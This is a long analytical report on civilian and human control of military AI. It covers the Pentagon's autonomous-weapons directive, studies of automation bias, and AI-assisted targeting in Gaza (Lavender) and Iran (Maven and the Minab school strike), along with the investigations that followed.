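| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
| Who approves fielding | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman |
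| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases, ships and vehicles, unless they select people as targets | Supervised weapons that attack only equipment, protecting crewed bases, ships and vehicles or deployed uncrewed ones |
| Waiver | Covers everything except the legal review | Covers the whole senior review, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The defensive exemption made sense when a delay could kill a ship's crew. The 2023 text extended it to uncrewed boats, where the case is weaker because a delay would lose only the boat.

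The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or software that is not part of a weapon system. The software exclusion may matter most. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present text, the three reviewers might never review a program that recommends a thousand buildings for ordinary aircraft to bomb, although its mistakes could kill far more people than one faulty drone could.

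A service that wants a weapon has a lot of influence over whether the reviewers see it. The directive tells the services to submit any system that needs approval and to document their reasons when they think a system is exempt. The working group advises on doubtful cases if a service asks. If the Navy described its boat as semi-autonomous, it could record that judgment and proceed.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate answer to the dangers of these weapons, wanted it to state more clearly who decides that a review is necessary. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual systems. The services may have avoided building such weapons, classed them as exempt or obtained approval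 in secret. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is true, and they would mean very different things for civilian control.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The deputy is a civilian, so the decision stays in civilian hands, but the directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since passed a law requiring the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and give its expected duration. The committees cannot veto the waiver, and the forces could use the weapon for four weeks before the committees hear of it.

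### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. It also does not ban any kind of weapon, as Horowitz confirmed to Breaking Defense when the revised version came out.

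Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The new doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that fast wars may require fully autonomous ones. It also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

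The official's answer may accurately describe current practice, if "AI" excludes older automation such as the Phalanx, a gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980 and picks its own targets when an operator switches it to automatic. But the answer does not describe the directive, and a member of Congress who relied on it would expect a safeguard that future weapons are not required to have.

### Control through design and command

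Horowitz helped rewrite the directive and later left the government. In May 2025 he argued in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people should stop using the word "loop" to describe human control, because it suggests constant supervision that even ordinary weapons do not have. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at an aircraft beyond visual range may be unable to call it back. The pilot and the commander use their judgment before the launch and are responsible for the result.

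Horowitz then imagines a missile with AI in its seeker, fired where jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which searches for a target using image recognition and destroys what it finds. Nobody can overrule it in flight. He considers the smarter seeker the main difference from existing missiles.

On this view, people control a weapon by designing it well, testing it under realistic conditions, refusing to field it if it fails, training its operators, and holding commanders responsible for where they use it. Requiring approval of each engagement would add little and could be disastrous. A ship facing more missiles than its crew can track needs a gun that works without human input. In a Pacific war, jamming might cut off every drone that needed approval to fire. Horowitz also thinks that some officers wrongly believe the directive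 forbids autonomous weapons and therefore hesitate to develop them. He finds it much easier to imagine reliable software for recognising ships and aircraft than for deciding whether a person is a combatant.

The comparison with a missile becomes weaker as a weapon searches for longer and over a wider area. A missile that searches a small part of the sky for thirty seconds, after a pilot has detected enemy aircraft there, leaves few choices to its software. Horowitz himself calls an uncrewed combat aircraft with permission to attack enemy bombers a harder case. If it patrolled for six hours, it could meet an airliner or a neutral aircraft that its commander had not considered. The directive reflects this difference by not counting a general class, such as a model of tank, as a specific group that an operator has selected. An aircraft sent to attack any bomber it found would therefore count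 as autonomous and need senior approval, but nobody would then have to confirm each bomber.

The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. The Air Force's inability to stop a missile in flight is also in some tension with these principles, although it could withdraw a faulty type of missile after the first accident.

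### Control over the particular attack

Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard called "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 began promoting in 2013. Its supporters have not agreed on a definition. Fuller versions require the person who authorises an attack to know what the weapon is likely to hit and who is nearby, to have enough time to think, and to be able to refuse in a way that stops the weapon. A person who presses a button every 20 seconds would not meet these requirements.

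One argument for it comes from the law of war. A commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. Both duties depend on facts that change. A convoy that was alone at noon may have a school bus beside it an hour later, and an official who approved the weapon two years earlier could not have taken that into account.

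Supporters also worry about responsibility. If software selects the wrong lorry, the commander can truthfully say that he never chose it, and the engineer can say that she never ordered an attack. Horowitz would hold the commander responsible. But inquiries rarely punish people for mistakes they could not foresee, and nobody lost a career over the Vincennes shootdown or the Kabul strike, where people made the fatal choices. Inquiries seem unlikely to be stricter when a machine made the choice.

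Others object on moral grounds, and better engineering would not remove their objection. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called such weapons "morally repugnant". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the narrower objection that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Good test results could eventually answer that objection.

One difficulty with this position is that the person at the scene may have less information than the machine. An enemy can also jam the link that lets the person refuse, and a blanket requirement to approve every shot would disable the Phalanx when its ship most needs it. The International Committee of the Red Cross tried to address that last problem in 2021 by proposing bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The proposal would allow others, with limits on their targets,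 area and duration of use.

Horowitz and his critics agree that an informed, accountable person must decide whether to use force. They disagree mostly about how long that person's judgment remains good. A decision to attack any warship in an empty stretch of ocean might hold for hours, but a decision to attack a target in a city might be out of date within a minute. A commander's limits on time and area therefore matter more than whether the weapon is called autonomous.

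Meaningful human control is also different from civilian control. Even if a sergeant considers every strike carefully, a defence minister has no power over those strikes unless the minister has set the sergeant's rules, can reach him or can read his records afterwards. The Pentagon's approvals give civilians a larger role, but they come long before anyone knows what the weapon will encounter.

### How people treat machine advice

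Before he wrote about humans in the loop, Horowitz studied how people use advice from machines. In an experiment published in 2024, he and the political scientist Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent each adviser sounded.

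People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to disregard its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random, but not the knowledge, so people who already knew something about AI may have differed in other ways. The result therefore doesn't show that a short training course could make officers rely on AI too readily.

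In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting. In two experiments, they showed 558 people a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to identify it and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their minds.

The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their initial answers were right about 70% of the time, but after the advice they were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, since the pictures had gone by quickly and participants had reason to suppose that the robot knew something. Holbrook's experiments show that advice can easily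 override what people saw for themselves, but not how often it would do so if they had learned that the robot was unreliable.

Neither study tested military officers. Surveys of American officers by Paul Lushenko, himself an Army officer, suggest that they are wary of AI weapons with little supervision. A 1998 experiment gives some reason to doubt that this wariness would hold under pressure. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator whose computer falsely reported an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Nearly all the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that such a message would not be enough by itself.

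It is unclear whether adding a person improves decisions. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but enough to matter over thousands of decisions. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and usually hurt when the AI was better.

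This supports Horowitz's doubts about adding an approver to an accurate weapon. But the experiments mostly counted correct answers, and an approver may have other uses, such as noticing that an attack is lawful but politically stupid.

Explanations from a system may not stop operators from trusting it too much. Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in 2025 and concluded that complicated or misleading explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. The Pentagon requires weapons to give operators "transparent feedback". It would need to test whether this feedback helps operators catch more errors, because feedback that makes them more confident could easily lead them to catch fewer.

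None of these experiments reproduces combat. Nobody dies if a participant is wrong, and participants have not gone without sleep or had a superior officer demanding targets. Fear might make officers trust a machine more than students do, or knowing that they will answer for a death might make them check its output more carefully. Officers also work in groups, whose members can catch an error or, as on the Vincennes, repeat it until others accept it as fact.

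Experience with a system also affects judgment, and a one-hour experiment can hardly test that effect. An officer who checks 50 recommendations a day from software that is wrong once in a thousand times would see an error about every 20 days. The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust their software, had about a minute to recognise a rare error. Armies could learn more by planting false targets in exercises with their own officers and software, but they seldom publish such results.

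### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges member states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it "in some or all circumstances". Britain belongs to the treaty. The United States does not, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon traditionally ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it. The answers for a rifle stay valid for decades. If a weapon selects its own targets, the lawyers also need engineers to tell them how well it distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

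An autonomous weapon can pass every test and still make mistakes in use. If it makes no wrong attacks in 1,000 trials, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, because a weapon with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. At that rate, 10,000 uses would produce about 30 wrong attacks.

Even with the same software, a change of setting can greatly increase the share of targets that are civilian. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. On a test range with 1,900 military lorries and 100 civilian ones, it would target about 1,805 military lorries and one civilian lorry. On a road near a town, with 100 military lorries and 1,900 civilian ones, it would target 95 military lorries and 19 civilian ones, so one in six of its targets would be civilian. A minister who had read only the test results would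 have expected about one in 1,800.

Software updates and new data can change how the drone behaves. Retraining it to recognise a new enemy vehicle may make it worse at recognising an ambulance. The Pentagon's directive requires further tests after changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. It sets no threshold for "substantially". A series of updates that each seem minor could together produce a weapon the reviewers never considered.

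The directive also requires engineers to be able to reprogram weapons rapidly. This is sensible, because an enemy who discovers how to fool a system will keep doing it until engineers fix the software. But working quickly gives them less time to check what else the fix changed.

The Pentagon needs to monitor weapons in service to notice such problems. The directive requires arrangements for this before fielding, but the GAO's survey of October 2026 found weaknesses in how officials followed the department's broader guidelines for responsible AI. Four of the ten project officials said their requirements did not match the guidelines, according to KJZZ, and the office that teaches people about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the Pentagon told the GAO that it was unlikely to fill the other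 posts, so early projects may not get much help later.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up reviews. In autumn 2026 it issued a memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones, many of which would fall under the directive's defensive exemption. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the announcement, states that lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. It also says the services should not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

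Small drones are an immediate threat, and repeating identical tests wastes time. But officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing to a task force, and those who take longer than 30 days can expect the applicant to notify the defence secretary's office. The announcement mentions no similar demand on officials who approve a request, so a reviewer with doubts will find it easier to approve.

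A minister can learn from a good review that one version of a weapon performed well against certain targets in certain conditions. To use that finding, the minister also needs to know which conditions nobody tested, who decides whether an update is minor, and what would make the forces stop using the weapon. Without those answers, a minister who approves one version may in effect approve all later ones.

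### The overdue revision of 2026

By May 2026 officials and legislators agreed that the directive was out of date. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing on 19 May at which Senator Joni Ernst pointed to the Pentagon's plan to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected the policy to change more often.

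On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules.

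Trump's order requires AI systems that respect the chain of command and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment" or tell the Pentagon to drop the phrase. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the order makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. That is consistent with civilian control because civilians head the chain, but they would still depend heavily on what their subordinates told them.

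The existing directive requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons and makes an under secretary responsible for setting minimum standards of reliability, but it contains no figures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive does not cover specific tests for AI. The new version could state how many errors are acceptable for each kind of target, or at least who must decide. Some commanders also want caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

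A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the software. It would also give each administration a regular chance to relax the rules without legislation, unless Congress passes something like the Senate's draft law.

### Scrutiny in the British Parliament

A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, spent most of 2023 taking evidence on AI in weapons from officers, engineers, lawyers and campaigners. In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep AI out of nuclear command, and give Parliament enough information to scrutinize policy.

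In its February 2024 reply, the government promised that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons, and repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it refused to adopt a definition of such weapons, which makes it difficult for Parliament to know which weapons it does not intend to develop. Ministers also prefer the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's phrase.

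British ministers sit in Parliament, where members can question them in public about a weapon, while members of Congress cannot question the president this way. But Parliament is weaker in other respects. The government does not publish its legal reviews of weapons, and Parliament has no counterpart to the American law on notice of waivers. Parliament also decides military spending in much less detail than Congress does, and a British government with a majority can usually ignore a critical report.

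The Lords committee had been set up for a single inquiry and dissolved when it finished. The Commons Defence Committee is permanent and could take up the subject each year, but it would need to see test results and records of software changes that the Ministry of Defence does not normally share.

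## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran, 2023–2026

The Pentagon's approvals apply to weapons that select their own targets, and the House of Lords inquiry mostly concerned them too. In Gaza and Iran, software helped choose targets, people approved the choices, and the strikes used ordinary bombs and missiles. Elected governments had full authority over both campaigns, but it is much less clear what they could have learned about a target before a strike.

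### What the Israeli officers described

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, and Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

They said Lavender learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, such as how they used their phones and which messaging groups they joined. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same habits and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which the army would treat someone as a suspected fighter. At one stage the system flagged as many as 37,000 people. Lowering the threshold added names, so the officers who set it also decided how many people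 to put at risk by mistake.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged that about 90% were correct. The army then let officers rely on the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, and approved dozens a day.

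If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The army did not attack everyone it flagged, so this is not an estimate of deaths. The error rate could have changed as the army moved the threshold.

Checking that the target was a man would catch most women on the list, since Hamas has few if any female fighters. It could not catch the wrongly flagged men the officers described, such as police and rescue workers whose phone use resembled a fighter's, men who shared a fighter's name, or men who had been given a fighter's old phone.

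Checking each of 37,000 names for twenty seconds takes about 206 hours. Checking each for ten minutes would take nearly 6,200 hours, which a hundred analysts could complete in eight working days. The army could easily have made longer checks, even though it was at war and needed analysts for other work.

According to the officers, another program sent an alert when a flagged man entered his home, and the army often bombed him there with his family. Even a perfectly accurate list would not have protected those families because in the early weeks, by the officers' account, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

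### The army's denial and the later evidence

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it would be lawful.

This dispute is partly about terminology, because a program that scores people for an officer to approve could also be called a tool for analysts. But the army and the six officers also disagree about whether anyone examined each target.

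Some later evidence supports the officers. The Guardian found a recording of a public lecture from early 2023 in which the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a similar tool. He said that it could use known members of a group to find others, that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021, and that people still made the decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the army had no software for identifying suspected militants, but it took place before the war, so it is not evidence about error rates or 20-second approvals during the fighting.

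The evidence on civilian deaths is stronger. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the high command had issued an order on 7 October 2023 letting officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said it had obeyed the law. The claims about the error rate and approval times still depend mainly on Abraham's sources, and the army has not published the records needed to check them.

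### What Israel's ministers, lawyers and judges could see

Israeli law puts the army under the authority of the government, so ministers could have lowered the limit on civilian deaths or required a longer check of each name. Early in the war, they instead pressed for looser rules. On 10 October 2023 the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, told troops he had released them from all restraints. It is not publicly known whether the cabinet ever discussed Lavender's threshold or its error rate.

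Ministers had some means of testing the army's claims. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that a military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. That was 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The army had publicly claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters. It disputed the reported figures, and a list of names would leave out fighters nobody could identify, but a minister could still have asked the army to explain the gap of about 11,000.

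Military lawyers advise Israeli commanders on targets and do not take orders from them on questions of law. They can say whether a strike on a Hamas fighter would be lawful, but they normally have to accept the intelligence officers' word that the man is a fighter. After a strike, a fact-finding body within the military examines suspicious incidents, and the army's chief lawyer decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The attorney general, a civilian, can review that decision, but mostly from a file the military prepared.

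In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army could kill civilians who took part in hostilities, but only if it had well-founded information about the person's identity and an independent investigation followed. If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second look at a name from a list known to be 10% wrong is hard to reconcile with that standard. The government could answer that members of Hamas's armed wing are not civilians and that Israel may attack them at any time, but that holds only if the army has identified them correctly, which is in dispute.

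No Israeli court is known to have examined Lavender. Anyone challenging a strike would first have to learn that the target's name came from Lavender, and the army keeps this information secret.

### How the Maven Smart System works

American commands use the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to plan and coordinate operations. Its display combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications. Maven classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles the details of a strike for people to approve. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven also used Claude, an AI model, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was then in dispute with the Pentagon.

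Pentagon figures published in 2024 suggest that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for this kind of software, and they measure whether it can recognise objects such as lorries or launchers in a picture. Recognising that a building has become a school is a different task that may require information from outside the picture.

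### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian officials have given death tolls of 168 and more than 175.

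The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the same compound. Amnesty International examined satellite images and found that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and markings for children's games. The school also had its own website.

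The account of how the site became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They told reporters that some American analysts had noticed the changes. One analyst recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

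In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's naval division was a high priority. Staff at Central Command, which ran the war, fed the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but the officials said Maven had reduced much of the work to several minutes.

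People then reviewed the site, a process that usually involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. This looks like a large-scale shared-source error. The imagery review is the hardest step to explain, because a recent photograph could have contradicted the label. The officials have not said how old the images were, or whether anyone asked the specialists to check what the building was for.

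Central Command's civilian-harm specialists might also have questioned the target. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units created under the 2022 plan, cutting several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the school site, partly because so few were left and partly because the command had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials were unsure whether one would have prevented the strike, though the school had a website, which would have made it relatively easy for specialists to find.

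The evidence for each part of this account varies a good deal.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the base years earlier | Commercial satellite images |
| An American missile hit the school | UN and Amnesty investigations; testimony by the head of Central Command |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed officials |
| Staff expected Maven to notice old data | Unnamed officials |
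| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |
| The Pentagon lost civilian-harm staff | Its inspector general, as well as unnamed officials |

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. An independent check might involve finding a recent image, searching for the address online and comparing the results with the file. If that took 30 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Finishing in one day would require 21 people working around the clock, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift.

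But many of these targets were prepared in advance, so 86 seconds greatly understates the time available. Planners had days to assess and approve the list before the assault, and the school had been behind its wall for about a decade. Central Command's original team of ten could have reviewed 1,000 targets, at half an hour each, in just over six working days. The one remaining specialist would have needed more than 62 working days, or about three months.

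Some targets need closer checking than others. A building on the edge of a town is more likely to have become a school than a radar on an empty hill. If a quick search for nearby homes, schools and clinics had cut the list to 200 targets, ten people could have checked them in ten hours.

Routine maintenance would have been easier still. If a command keeps 10,000 fixed targets on file, spending half an hour a year on each would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. By comparison, Palantir's contract for Maven is worth $1.3 billion.

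Speed had a military purpose. Iran's commanders and missile launchers could move once the bombing began, and surprise probably saved American lives. But buildings cannot move, although the people and equipment in them can, so a president who wanted the fastest possible assault could still have held back fixed targets with old files for a day or two, if he had known which ones they were.

President Donald Trump and Hegseth could have asked how many of the 1,000 targets were near civilians and when someone had last looked at each, without studying the targets themselves. There is no public record of whether either man asked, or of what Central Command would have answered. They had the authority to remove the school from the list and at least a few days to do it. Current Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight, but nobody following the missiles knew what they were about to hit.

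### Two accounts of the software's part

Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation say that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven. Those staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias, because staff trusted the software to perform a check it may never have been designed for.

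Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They also said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, rather than AI, were to blame for the strike. They said people had kept an inaccurate database and Maven had processed the data they gave it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said much the same to Military Times, although he had no inside knowledge of the strike and has a commercial interest in this kind of technology.

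These accounts are compatible. The old label explains why the school was on the list, and misplaced trust in Maven could explain why it stayed there. The same thing could have happened without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. Reviewers checked databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead.

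Maven may still have made the mistake more likely. When people compile a target list over several hours, they handle each file, and one of them might notice a playground. Without the software, it would also have been much harder to prepare so many targets in the time allowed. Maven let the administration launch a larger assault on short notice, while fewer people than before were checking its targets.

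After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible use of software, which can consistently compare thousands of images with old records. But the features would have helped at Minab only if they could have checked the 2019 note or a recent image as well as the main database.

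The Pentagon has continued to expand Maven. In March 2026, within weeks of the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made it an official long-term programme and pressed all the armed services to adopt it by September.

### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke about the investigation. By 11 March the New York Times was reporting a preliminary military finding of US responsibility, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described the incident as a "targeting error". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability on 12 March.

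On 24 June, Trump said of the strike on a school in Iran, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three weeks later he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. By then Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

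Either the president had not received his own military's findings, or he had received them and said something else. The first would mean that information had not reached the civilian at the top of the chain of command, as on the morning of the Vincennes shootdown. The second would mean that he had the information but Congress and the public did not, as with the bombing of Cambodia. When reporters asked when the White House had learned that the strike was a mistake, a senior official cited the continuing investigation.

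Members of Congress have mostly had to seek answers by letter. In early March, 46 Democratic senators asked for an explanation, and on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In July, more than two dozen senators gave the administration a week to disclose its findings, saying there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of the strike. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had no updates.

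The officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources saying that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth again on 8 October. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

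There can be good reasons to delay such an investigation. Cooper called it complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and a full report would reveal how the United States chooses targets in a war that has not ended. These reasons would justify redacting parts of the report, but they do not explain why the Pentagon could not confirm whose missile it was, especially after Cooper had largely done so.

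A letter from the minority party has no legal force, and the Republicans who controlled both chambers did not compel the Pentagon to answer. A provision in the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could still delay handing it over for a long time, without breaking that requirement, by leaving the report unfinished.

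In November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, tried to impeach Hegseth. His resolution mainly concerned the conduct and legality of the Iran war, but it also cited the cuts to civilian-harm staff before the school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). The House voted 211 to 204 to send it to committee, which effectively ended the attempt. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to investigate the Pentagon, as NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) reported. Their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report, which is more likely to produce it than another letter.

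### The UN mission's findings

The first official body to publish detailed findings on Minab was the UN Human Rights Council's independent fact-finding mission on Iran, created in 2022 and chaired by the Bangladeshi lawyer Sara Hossain. In September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd, where 22 civilians died. Central Command has denied carrying out the Lamerd strike.

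The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. Amnesty's evidence supports the same conclusion, because guided weapons hit the school and 12 separate structures inside the compound.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's more contentious finding, that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials did not mention that intelligence in their account and described an old label as the main problem. Both accounts could be true, since a report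 of a commander would seem more believable at a site the database labeled a Guard facility.

If the reviewers were as confident as the officials say, it is hard to argue that they knew they might be hitting a school. The case for recklessness is stronger against those who ordered a very large assault on short notice after most of the people who check for civilians had gone. Even without knowing anything about Minab, they could have known that this made mistakes more likely. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether anyone warned them.

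The mission did not have those records. It wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court's, and the report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious, and the State Department gave the findings no credibility, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the council. But in the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for killing protesters, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so the report is difficult to dismiss as a defence of Tehran.

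### The inspector general and the approval button

In a broader review of the civilian-harm programme, released in May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, that funding had ended for the platform meant to manage data on civilian harm, and that the senior committee supervising the work had stopped meeting. Military Times summarised the findings in September.

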